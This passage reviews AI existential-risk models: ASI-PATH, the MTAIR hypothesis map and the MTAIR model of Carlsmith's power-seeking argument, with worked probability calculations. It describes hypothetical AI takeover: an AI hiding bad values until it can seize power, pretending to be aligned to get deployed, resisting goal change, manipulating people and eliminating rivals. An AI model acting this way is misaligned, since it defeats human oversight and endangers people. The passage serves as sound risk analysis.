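On containment, Bostrom expects that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to seize power. Goertzel thinks it would reveal its bad values before it learned to hide them, which would give people time to act. On human efforts to make the goals safe, Bostrom thinks giving an AI human values is very difficult, while Goertzel thinks it is harder than teaching it most other things but not extraordinarily hard. Bostrom also expects an AI to protect its existing goals from change, whereas Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds might converge on universal values,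 which could resemble human ones.

The estimates are Baum and colleagues' interpretation of what each man's arguments imply. They also weighted the two positions by how plausible they found them, siding mostly with Goertzel on the first two questions and with Bostrom on the third. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures.

| | Bostrom | Goertzel | Baum and colleagues' weights | Equal weights |
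|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Published total | 51% | 10% | 25% | 26% |
| Upper bound from the least likely condition | 60% | 40% | 51% | 55% |
| Possible totals if the dependence is unknown | 45–60% | 0–40% | 0–51% | 0–55% |

Baum and colleagues multiply the probabilities because all the gates are AND gates. Multiplying is valid only if the conditions are independent or each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Otherwise, the figures for Goertzel allow any overall probability from zero to 40 percent.

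Baum and colleagues average the two views on each condition before multiplying, which also assumes that who is right about containment is unrelated to who is right about goals. If Bostrom and Goertzel were instead equally likely to be right about everything, the total would be the average of 51 and 10 percent, or about 31 percent, compared with the published 26 percent.

The assumption that someone will certainly build a seed AI has a larger effect. Baum and colleagues thought the probability was far below 100 percent and that their 25 percent total was therefore probably too high. If the probability of a seed AI were 20 percent, the total would fall to about 5 percent and could not exceed 20 percent however the events depended on one another. By their own account, they made the estimates with little effort, and some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

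They also use the model to examine confinement. Strong restrictions make it harder for an AI to gain a DSA, but they may also limit its contact with people and so its chances of learning human values. Suppose confinement lowers the chance that containment fails from 51 to 40 percent but raises the chance that humans fail to make the goals safe from 55 to 75 percent. If the third condition is unchanged, the probability of catastrophe rises from 25 to 27 percent, even though its upper bound falls from 51 to 40 percent.

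### Catastrophes outside the tree

ASI-PATH leaves out superintelligence that people build without takeoff. In the tree in Barrett and Baum's companion chapter, humans can build a superintelligence either directly or through a self-improving seed AI, so a seed AI is no longer necessary. If the self-improving path has a 20 percent chance of producing a superintelligence and the direct path has an independent 30 percent chance, the bound from this part of the tree rises from 20 to 44 percent.

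An AI could also do enormous damage without being able to dominate the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. An AI with that lead might try to take over too early and fail, but kill hundreds of millions of people in the attempt.

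The tree also mostly omits human misuse. It includes a rogue developer or misguided authority interfering with a self-improving AI's goals, but not someone using a weaker system to make a weapon.

The tree also omits gradual loss of control, including routes without a single dominant AI, which the MTAIR hypothesis map covers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes one way this could begin, in which people deliberately put highly capable AI in charge of critical systems and then lose control of those systems. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that a superintelligence's dominance over humanity is not a catastrophe in itself. Their total would therefore exclude a future in which people survived comfortably but had permanently lost control.

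In a model that includes these other dangers, the absence of a seed AI is only a partial defeater.

Baum's *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024) considers both a rapid takeover by one system and a gradual takeover by many systems that come to run the economy. He lists six capabilities that could help AI take over, including self-improvement, hacking and economic productivity, but says that none may be strictly necessary. His formula multiplies a term for takeover, which depends on all six capabilities, by a term for dangerous goals. If an AI could not improve itself, takeover might be less likely in this model, but catastrophe would not be ruled out, as it is in ASI-PATH.

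## The MTAIR hypothesis map (2021–2022)

The map from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project includes gradual loss of control and human misuse, both of which ASI-PATH mostly leaves out. The map's routes lead to four outcomes, and a shared node can affect those outcomes differently. Every route closes if nobody builds advanced AI, but if one AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), some routes open and others close.

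### From a diagram of disagreements to a model

The MTAIR project started from a diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). The diagram mapped important and disputed hypotheses about alignment and the connections between them, so that researchers could find out where they disagreed. It left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among people working on AI safety, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal.

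A map of disagreements can reasonably leave out agreed premises, but this can hide a possibility that would block every route. If the orthogonality thesis were false, for example, very intelligent AI might come to have safe goals without human help, which would block every route in ASI-PATH. A diagram of only disputed hypotheses has no node for this possibility if everyone consulted thinks it unlikely.

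Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the MTAIR project. The laboratory funded the project's first year, and Cottier joined the team. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced a preliminary version of the map as a series of online posts by different members. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) then summarized the work in a report based on a literature review and discussions with experts.

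The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing decision models and calculating their results. Some nodes represent single hypotheses, and others are modules that contain smaller maps. Small squares represent AND, OR and NOT. A node that matters in several places often has copies, called aliases, which link back to the original. A reader who mistook these copies for separate conditions would treat routes that share a condition as independent.

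### Arrows without causes, nodes without numbers

The team warns that the map is "not a causal model per se". An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change the estimate for the second. Some arrows also point from cause to effect, but others point the opposite way. For example, one runs from the date when advanced AI arrives to the number of scientific breakthroughs still needed to build it, because few breakthroughs can remain if the date is close. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* tells readers that it is fine if this feels backwards.

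A government deciding whether to delay advanced AI could be misled if it read the map's arrows as causes. In the map, having few breakthroughs left makes a sudden jump in AI's abilities more likely. The government might conclude that a ten-year ban would make progress smoother by increasing the number of breakthroughs needed, but a ban would not change how many scientific problems there are to solve.

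The map also had few numbers. The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and run the model many times, each time choosing a random value for each uncertain node, to see how often each outcome occurred. In 2021, Englander told a reader that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or begun formally collecting experts' estimates.

One reason for the delay was that experts may use the same terms to mean different things. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes a preliminary exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. The team had tried its methods internally but not with outside experts. The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as doubts about long-term forecasting and about the structure of the map. Such doubts affect every route at once, so adding routes would not reduce them.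 The team acknowledged that the map might be more valuable than any numbers put into it.

The 2022 report describes an initial software version that could take probability estimates. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* notes that the team used the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI as the "inside view" in a software demonstration. The posts about the map itself give no probabilities for its four outcomes.

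### When advanced AI arrives

The map's term for advanced AI is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. The machines may do this individually or collectively, so many specialised systems together could count as HLMI even if no single system matched a person. This broad definition makes HLMI more likely, but it also reduces the leak because fewer dangerous systems fall outside it.

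A module on hardware estimates how much computing power an HLMI project could buy each year by dividing its likely budget by the price of computing. Without a race to build HLMI, the team expects budgets to grow roughly with the world economy once the recent surge in spending ends. If companies race, budgets grow until their share of the economy is similar to that of technology firms' research budgets. A large government project could spend about 1 percent of the richest country's GDP, which the team compares with the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project.

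Computing power then feeds a module on AI progress, which covers seven approaches to HLMI, including extending today's deep learning, simulating evolution, emulating a human brain, and a catch-all for methods nobody has thought of yet. An approach succeeds when both its hardware and software are ready, and HLMI arrives when the first approach succeeds.

The team points out that this structure can bias the date in two directions. If the estimate for each approach contains an independent error, the earliest date is likely to be too early. But each approach also has to wait for the later of its hardware and software, which tends to make the date too late. The team did not know which bias was larger and left both uncorrected. An error in the date would carry over into the upper bound that the absence of HLMI puts on the total.

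The module also uses methods that do not examine each approach separately. One compares HLMI with other ambitious scientific projects and assumes that the longer people try without success, the less likely they are to succeed in the next year. If people have been trying for Y years, the chance of success in the next year is

P = 1 / (Y + m)

where m depends on how often comparable projects succeed. In the team's example, the count starts in 1956 and m is 44, which gives a 0.9 percent chance of HLMI in 2022. A second comparison, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, gives 0.3 percent.

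Applying the formula every year from 2022 to 2100 gives a 42 percent chance of HLMI by the end of the century on the first comparison and about 20 percent on the second. If every route to catastrophe needs HLMI, these figures would also be upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe by then. Neither figure is an MTAIR forecast. The team called its first example dubious and planned to combine this method with the others. The method ignores everything about AI progress except that HLMI had not arrived by 2021.

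### Takeoff speed and the lead over rivals

In the map, takeoff is the whole transition from roughly HLMI-level AI to superintelligence. This transition need not involve a self-improving seed AI, as it does in ASI-PATH. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* divides the subject into four questions: whether abilities jump suddenly around the time HLMI arrives, whether AI that improves AI causes an intelligence explosion, how fast the economy then grows, and whether HLMI is spread among many comparable systems or concentrated in a few.

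Researchers who agree on one of these questions may disagree on another. On the team's reading, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump that leaves HLMI concentrated, while Christiano expects smoother progress and many comparable systems. The economist Robin Hanson, like Christiano, expects HLMI to be spread out. He expects the economy to double every few weeks or months, but without an intelligence explosion.

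The intelligence-explosion module has its own defeaters. Better software cannot set off an explosion if improvements become rapidly harder, if intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, or if progress has to wait for physical processes that nobody can speed up. The module also has a hardware route, in which HLMIs design better hardware that runs more HLMIs, and these improve the hardware further. Notes accompanying the post mention a third possibility that the module leaves out, that hardware and software improvements might together sustain an explosion even if neither could do so alone. Someone who ruled out the module's two routes and set the probability of an intelligence explosion to zero would miss this leak.

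Several things could concentrate HLMI in a few projects. If AI abilities jump suddenly, one project will probably reach HLMI first. High fixed costs keep competitors out, and fast growth makes it harder for trailing projects to catch up. A race encourages secrecy and makes leading projects more likely to eliminate or absorb those behind them. An incorrigible HLMI (one that resists correction) might also be more likely to eliminate rivals.

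A race therefore affects at least two parts of the map. Bigger budgets could bring HLMI sooner, and secrecy and takeovers of rivals could leave it in fewer hands. But even an intelligence explosion would not guarantee concentration, because every project might speed up equally.

### How HLMI could end up misaligned

In the map, misaligned HLMI occurs only if HLMI arrives, nobody has found a way to align it beforehand, and people cannot correct its behaviour as they go. Either aligning HLMI beforehand or correcting it along the way would therefore be enough to prevent this outcome.

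Safety research affects both. Some research aims to give AI the right goals the first time, and its success depends less on how fast AI improves afterwards. Other research aims to make AI corrigible, so that developers can fix dangerous behaviour as it appears. If HLMI is incorrigible, developers have to notice the problem and stop it before the AI becomes too capable, which is harder if the AI deceives them or progress is fast. AI systems close to HLMI might also help by solving safety problems faster than they improve AI's abilities.

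The time left for safety research depends on when HLMI arrives, and which kinds of research matter depends on the type of HLMI. The team found the effect of this research especially hard to model and called its attempt approximate.

### Four ways to lose the future

The map stops at what the team calls "points of no return", after which an existential catastrophe is very likely. It divides them mainly by whether one project or coalition gains a DSA. A project or coalition could do so by forming an alliance of several HLMIs, reaching HLMI before any competitor, or pulling ahead of existing competitors. In each case, governments and other institutions, including rival HLMI projects, must fail to stop it.

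The team was very uncertain how large a lead a DSA would require. One calculation in the map assumes that a project could dominate the world without force or manipulation once it produced more than half of world GDP. If the project starts with 1 percent of world output and the rest of the economy does not grow, it must double in size about 6.6 times to match everyone else. It would need a lead of about seven months if it doubled every month, or almost seven years if it doubled every year. A smaller lead could be enough if the project used manipulation. The team gives the example of Hitler, who gained control of Germany mostly through its political system, without first owning most of its economy.

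If a project with a DSA would use it to cause an existential catastrophe, the outcome is Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI. Despite its name, this outcome includes human misuse, where the AI does what its developers want but the developers have terrible aims.

The other three outcomes come under Loss of Control and require that nobody gains a DSA. In a Slow-rolling Catastrophe, many HLMIs pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, and civilization gradually and irreversibly goes off course. In a Correlated Automation Failure, misaligned HLMIs seek influence and collectively take power from humans. In Extreme Moloch, named after the essay *Meditations on Moloch*, AI helps people and groups pursue what they want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value.

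The table shows what each outcome needs.

| Upstream node | Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI | Slow-rolling Catastrophe | Correlated Automation Failure | Extreme Moloch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI arrives | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| A project or coalition gains a DSA | Required | Must not happen | Must not happen | Must not happen |
| HLMI is technically misaligned | Required, except for human misuse | Required | Required | Not required |
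| HLMI seeks influence | Required, unless humans direct it to seize power | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Society depends on AI | Not required | Probably required | Probably required | Not required |
| AI's goals differ disastrously from what people want | No separate condition | Required | No separate condition | Not required |
| Competition destroys most of what people value | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

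### What the shared nodes block

All four outcomes need HLMI, so its absence is a shared defeater. Successful alignment is only a partial defeater. It prevents a Slow-rolling Catastrophe, a Correlated Automation Failure and a takeover by an AI with its own dangerous goals. But people with a DSA could still use an aligned AI to cause a catastrophe, and competing groups could still bring about Extreme Moloch. Cappelen and colleagues define alignment more broadly, so that successful alignment would prevent these outcomes too.

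Whether an AI seeks influence is also a shared node. The team calls an AI influence-seeking if it tries to become better at manipulating people to help it achieve other goals. Without such behaviour, there would be no Correlated Automation Failure, and a project would seize power only if humans told it to. People would also notice the AI's misbehaviour more easily and have a better chance of correcting it. A Slow-rolling Catastrophe and Extreme Moloch could still happen.

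Whether anyone gains a DSA determines which outcomes are possible. Preventing one rules out Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI but leaves the three loss-of-control outcomes possible. If someone gains a DSA, those three are impossible, and the danger comes from whoever or whatever controls the leading project. A policy that makes a DSA less likely therefore shifts some probability from the outcomes that require a DSA to the loss-of-control outcomes, and also changes their combined probability.

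### A toy calculation

A simplified version of the map with invented numbers can show how large these effects might be. Suppose HLMI has an 80 percent chance of arriving. If it arrives, it has a 40 percent chance of being misaligned and an independent 30 percent chance of giving some project a DSA.

With a DSA, misalignment always leads to catastrophe. If the AI is aligned, there is still a 10 percent chance that ill-intentioned humans use it to cause one. The probability of catastrophe given a DSA is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46 percent.

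Without a DSA, misalignment leads to catastrophe half the time, and destructive competition independently causes one 10 percent of the time. The first danger has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, so the chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 28 percent. Combining the two cases gives

total = 0.8 × (0.3 × 0.46 + 0.7 × 0.28) = 26.7%

This version combines a Slow-rolling Catastrophe and a Correlated Automation Failure into a single danger and leaves out separate nodes for influence-seeking and society's dependence on AI. The next table shows the effect of fixing one node while the other numbers stay the same.

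| Case | Catastrophe with a DSA | Catastrophe without a DSA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 11.0% | 15.7% | 26.7% |
| HLMI never arrives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alignment is solved | 2.4% | 5.6% | 8% |
| A DSA is certain if HLMI arrives | 36.8% | 0% | 36.8% |
| Nobody gains a DSA | 0% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

The total is proportional to the chance that HLMI arrives, so halving that chance to 40 percent would halve the total to 13.4 percent. Solving alignment would cut the original total by more than two-thirds, to 8 percent, with the remaining risk coming from misuse and destructive competition. If HLMI were certain to be misaligned, the total would rise to 54.8 percent.

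Preventing a DSA removes 11 percentage points of risk from one side of the table but adds 6.7 points to the other, for a net reduction of 4.3 points. A forecaster who ignored the catastrophes that prevention makes possible would overstate the benefit by a factor of about two and a half.

With different numbers, preventing a DSA could raise the total risk, even though a DSA makes a takeover by misaligned AI possible. If destructive competition had a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of 10 percent, the total would be 41.6 percent without a DSA and still 36.8 percent if a DSA were certain. Deciding whether to prevent a DSA therefore requires estimates for both groups of outcomes.

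### Takeoff speed at several points

Misalignment and a DSA are not independent in the map, although it is convenient to assume they are. A fast takeoff gives people less time to correct a misaligned AI and tends to widen the gap between the leading project and its rivals. An incorrigible AI could also make both misalignment and concentration more likely.

Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the probability of misalignment is 60 percent and that of a DSA is 50 percent. If it is slow, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. The averages are 40 and 30 percent, as in the original calculation. Suppose also that the two events are independent once the speed is known. With the other numbers unchanged, the total is 40.4 percent for a fast takeoff and 15.9 percent for a slow one. The average is 28.2 percent, compared with 26.7 percent when takeoff speed was left out.

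As in the review-board example for ASI-PATH, the total rises because one factor, here takeoff speed, affects two steps of the same route. Once HLMI has arrived, the chance of both misalignment and a DSA rises from 12 to 16 percent.

Takeoff speed also affects the routes without a DSA. The team expects faster economic growth after HLMI to make society more dependent on AI, which would make it harder to switch the systems off or recover from a collapse. Fast growth could therefore make loss of control more likely in a world where no one has a DSA, while also making such a world less likely. The map's arrows show both effects, but comparing their sizes would require numbers.

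### Where the map is too simple

The team says the boundaries between its outcomes are too sharp and the map's logic is more binary than the team can justify. For example, a project might control one large region while many other AI systems compete elsewhere. In the map, a DSA either exists or does not, and the loss-of-control outcomes are possible only if it does not. In a less strict version, a DSA might make those outcomes rare without ruling them out. When a DSA is certain, the toy table gives catastrophes without a DSA a probability of 0%. This figure follows from the definitions, so it is not evidence that a dominant project would prevent every gradual failure.

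The map also omits recovery from a temporary loss of control. This makes the total too high if people sometimes regain control and the probabilities do not already reflect that. In the toy calculation, if people recovered from one in five of the catastrophes that do not involve a DSA, the total would fall from 26.7 to 23.6 percent. Recovery would be harder if people could no longer run essential services without AI.

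Finally, the map leaves out worlds in which some HLMIs are aligned and others are not. Suppose ten projects each build an HLMI with an independent 40 percent chance of being misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 99.4 percent, but the chance that at least one is aligned is even higher. A single yes-or-no node for misalignment cannot represent this mixture. The danger would depend on whether the aligned systems could restrain the others, which would in turn depend on which systems were more capable and who controlled them.

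## The MTAIR team's model of Carlsmith's argument (2023)

The MTAIR team's earlier map had many routes to catastrophe and almost no numbers, while the team's 2023 model has only one route but gives a probability for every step. The steps come from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report in which Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for fearing an AI takeover into six premises and estimated how likely each one was. The catastrophe he describes requires all six premises to be true, just as a catastrophe in ASI-PATH requires all six of its conditions.

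### Six premises and their probabilities

The argument is about what could happen by 2070 if people build APS systems, which are AI systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, using models of the world to pursue objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their models represent fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

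Carlsmith counts such a system as misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways in the situations it meets after deployment. A system with bad objectives could still count as aligned if monitoring or limited abilities kept it from ever acting on them.

| Premise | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
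| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

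Each estimate after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the six numbers can be multiplied.

Carlsmith doubts the second premise mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most tasks without together amounting to an APS system. He finds the third hard to judge. Developers using methods like today's machine learning select systems for good measured behaviour without directly controlling their objectives, which makes misalignment more likely. But the premise also requires a misaligned system to look attractive to deploy. The system might achieve this by pretending to be aligned, though only if deployment served its objectives and nobody detected the deception. Competition might also lead developers to deploy systems they knew were risky.

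On the fourth premise, he expects smaller failures to give some warning, but he is pessimistic about international coordination and thinks less responsible developers would put pressure on the rest. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might still regain control. He says he has not thought much about the sixth, which would be false if, for example, the AI systems that took over created a good future.

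Carlsmith describes his total of about 5 percent as highly unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note to the report that raised his estimate to more than 10 percent but gave no new figures for the individual premises.

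### How each premise limits the total

Every running product in the table is an upper bound on the final figure. Someone who accepts the first three estimates cannot reach a final figure above 20.8 percent, even if they are certain that misaligned systems would then take over and ruin the future.

For the total to reach 10 percent with the first three estimates unchanged, the product of the last three would have to rise from about 25 percent in the original to at least 48 percent. Raising the first estimate alone would not be enough, because the total would be only 7.9 percent even if APS systems were certain to become feasible by 2070.

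These bounds assume no leak. Carlsmith says there is a small one, because misaligned AI could take power even if one or more of the six premises were false. People might build APS systems out of curiosity even without strong incentives, or a system that did not qualify as APS might seek power anyway. He would add "a percentage point or two" to the total for such cases. Since there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one premise is false, this implies a leak between 1 and 2 percent. The leak covers only misaligned power-seeking and excludes, for instance, people using AI to seize power for themselves.

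Several conditions outside the table's chain of premises affect more than one premise. Fierce competition makes risky systems more attractive to deploy (premise 3) and puts pressure on cautious developers (premise 4). Rapid AI progress leaves less time to learn from early failures, which makes both large-scale damage and permanent disempowerment more likely. These shared conditions have no rows of their own, so the estimates for the premises have to include their effects.

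One such dependence can be calculated from a shorter version of the argument in the report's appendix. There, Carlsmith drops the premise about incentives and lowers his estimate for hard alignment from 40 to 35 percent, because weak incentives would make misaligned systems less attractive to deploy. If strong incentives are 80 percent likely, and hard alignment is 40 percent likely with them, an average of 35 percent implies that hard alignment is only 15 percent likely without them. The shorter version's three premises have probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises did not affect his judgement.

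### The Analytica model

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the MTAIR team turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. A user can enter six probabilities or select those given by Carlsmith or his reviewers. The reviewers were AI safety researchers whom the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked to comment on his report. The model multiplies the six probabilities and shows the product after each step. Some reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the division into six premises.

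The model can also represent second-order uncertainty, which here means the spread of reviewers' estimates for each premise. For each premise, it converts every reviewer's probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to the results. Converting the curve back into probabilities gives a logit-normal distribution, which stays between 0 and 100 percent. The model then repeatedly draws a value for each premise and multiplies the six values.

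The results come from different settings, so they should not be compared as if they were rival estimates of the same quantity.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| One set of example inputs | 0.37% |
| Reviewers' own estimates, with no distributions | Median of 9.15% |
| Median of the reviewers' answers, with distributions fitted to their spread | About 10% of experts would give a total above 17%, and about 5% a total above 27% |
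| Carlsmith's estimates, with increasing second-order uncertainty | Median falls from 5% to about 0.75%; mean almost unchanged |

For the first premise, the fitted distribution for the selected experts is almost uniform, so an expert is about as likely to give a very low probability as a very high one. The mean is about 50 percent, so someone who gave these experts equal weight would get an upper bound of about 50 percent from this premise, although an individual expert's bound might be 10 or 90 percent.

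The team also wanted to allow for what it calls outside-view considerations, which bear on the whole argument. The idea that a more intelligent species might displace humans, as humans displaced other animals, supports concern about AI. Other considerations support scepticism, such as the poor record of earlier predictions of extinction and of forecasts about transformative technologies. People who predict disasters may also underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them.

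Users judge how much risk these considerations imply and how much weight to give them relative to the six premises. This weighting can weaken a defeater. Suppose someone sets premise 1 to zero, so the six-premise argument gives zero, but gets 4 percent from the outside view. A simple average of the two is 2 percent. That makes sense if the outside-view estimate includes catastrophes without APS systems; otherwise, that estimate should also be zero.

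### Why uncertainty lowers the median

The drop from 5 to 0.75 percent comes from multiplying the premises' probabilities. A very low value for one premise makes the whole product very low, while a very high value leaves the product of the others almost unchanged. Wider distributions produce more very low values, so more of the simulated totals are tiny. The drop is therefore a result of the arithmetic and doesn't show that being less sure about the premises makes the world safer.

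But some of the remaining totals are large, and these keep the mean up. The mean falls slightly because the team held the median for each premise fixed when it widened the distributions. Widening a logit-normal distribution this way moves its mean towards 50 percent, so the means fall for premises above 50 percent and rise for the two at 40 percent, with a small net effect on the total. If the values for the six premises are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so the mean total would not have changed if the team had held the mean for each premise fixed instead.

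Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, drew a much stronger conclusion from the falling median. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed the six-premise argument but assumed that advanced AI would be invented and excluded deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent. Bates then created thousands of artificial respondents by picking a random person's answer to each question, and multiplied each respondent's answers together. Bates gives 1.6 percent as the best estimate of the risk and says that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3 percent.

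The 1.6 percent figure is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low estimates much more weight than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same simulated totals is about 9.65 percent. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean to combine several people's estimates of one event, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how often a catastrophe would happen across several possible situations.

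Suppose one of ten analyses is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Nine put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and one puts it at 60 percent. The median is 1 percent, but the overall probability of catastrophe is the mean, 6.9 percent, and that is the probability to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Bates argues more convincingly that the spread of estimates matters as well as the average. If the risk is probably either negligible or very high, a plan designed for a moderate risk could be wrong in both cases, and it would be worth spending resources to find out which is true.

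The essay took its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have not detected any alien civilisations. The usual approach multiplies several very uncertain factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Greater uncertainty about those factors makes it more likely that the number is below one and that humans are alone. The MTAIR team explains that this question depends on how often the product is very low, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe is the mean over all the possibilities.

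### Covariance between the estimates

The mean stays almost the same only if the values for the premises vary independently. When they don't, the correct relationship for any two of them is

E[xy] = E[x]·E[y] + cov(x, y)

E is again the average, and the covariance cov(x, y) is positive when x and y tend to be high or low together. The team acknowledges in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* that the covariances are probably not zero, but the model leaves them out.

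An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an optimistic and a pessimistic view of AI are equally likely to be right. On the optimistic view, alignment is fairly easy and people are good at recovering from failures, so premises 3 and 5 each have a probability of 10 percent. On the pessimistic view, each has a probability of 70 percent. Premises 3 and 5 are independent given either view, and the other four premises have the same probabilities as in the original estimates.

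| | Optimistic view | Pessimistic view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Premise 5 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both premises | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| All six premises | 0.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% |

The averages for the two premises match Carlsmith's estimates. Multiplying them gives 16 percent, but the chance that both are true is 25 percent, which raises the total from 5.1 to about 8 percent. Which view is right affects two steps of the same route, as takeoff speed did in the toy version of the MTAIR map. The 20.8 percent bound from the first three premises still holds.

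The original 5.1 percent needs this correction only if Carlsmith estimated each premise from his overall average of the two views. If premise 3 is true, the probability of the pessimistic view rises from 50 to 87.5 percent. Someone who took this into account would give premise 5 a probability of 62.5 percent, and 40 percent times 62.5 percent is 25 percent. An estimate that properly assumes the earlier premises therefore already includes the dependence, and adding a covariance would count it twice.

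Carlsmith defined his estimates as conditional, which suggests that 5.1 percent should stand. But he also warned that people may struggle to imagine fully changing their minds about the earlier premises, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The report does not show how well he avoided this mistake himself.

Combining several reviewers' answers creates a separate problem, even if each reviewer's estimates are perfectly conditional. The Analytica model fits a separate distribution to each premise and draws from them independently, so it can combine an optimist's answer on alignment with a pessimist's answer on recovery. But a reviewer who is worried about one may usually be worried about the other. Baum and colleagues mixed views in the same way when they averaged Bostrom's and Goertzel's views one condition at a time.

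The survey behind *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and averaging the products gives about 17.3 percent. When the answers come from randomly mixed respondents, the average is about 9.6 percent. Missing answers make the comparison inexact, but it suggests that mixing removed a large part of the risk that respondents had reported. Independent draws are therefore a poor summary of what respondents believed, although the higher figure is not necessarily closer to the truth, because respondents may have been consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic.

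### What has to go wrong, and what has to go right

In the six-premise argument, a catastrophe happens only if several things go wrong, but the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that humanity survives only if several things go right. According to the MTAIR team, he points to the many groups working on advanced AI, any one of which might cause a catastrophe. To prevent this, somebody would have to build an aligned system and quickly use it to end the danger from all the other groups.

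Merely rewording the premises does not change the result of a calculation with single numbers. Carlsmith rewords his premises in his appendix, where the first becomes the claim that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070, with a probability of 35 percent. He gets a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which matches his original total.

The estimated risk depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires every event on the list. Someone who is unsure about everything might give each of six independent events a probability of 60 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then about 5 percent if catastrophe requires all six events, and about 95 percent if survival requires all six. Second-order uncertainty lowers the median risk in the first case and raises it in the second, but neither change alone justifies feeling safer or more worried.

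Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that people could survive the threat from AI without a complete plan. As the team presents his argument, people have never dealt with earlier threats by following a clear path to permanent safety, and they might muddle through this one too. A list of everything that must go right leaves out such unplanned successes. If some items on the list have substitutes, multiplying the probabilities of all the items underestimates the chance of survival.

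Soares's position depends on his expectations that alignment is extremely difficult, that AI will improve quickly, and that countermeasures are unlikely to work. Someone who shares them can reasonably treat disaster as the default, while someone who expects many chances to notice and correct mistakes has good reason to prefer the six-premise structure. The MTAIR team is uncertain which structure is right and proposes building both in detail and comparing them. It suggests basing the model that treats disaster as the default on an existing report in which survival depends on technical alignment, deployment decisions and coordination.

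A shared node has opposite effects in the two structures. Suppose a node is equally likely to be in either of two states, and each of two events has a probability of 10 percent in one state and 70 percent in the other. In the first row below, the events are failures and catastrophe requires both, while in the second they are successes and survival requires both.

| | Total if the events are independent | Total if they share the node |
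|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs both failures | 16% | 25% |
| Survival needs both successes | 84% | 75% |

Sharing the node raises the risk in the first row, as with backup systems, and lowers it in the second, as with alternative routes. A modeller who leaves out a shared cause, such as how hard alignment is, will therefore understate the risk in the first structure and overstate it in the second.

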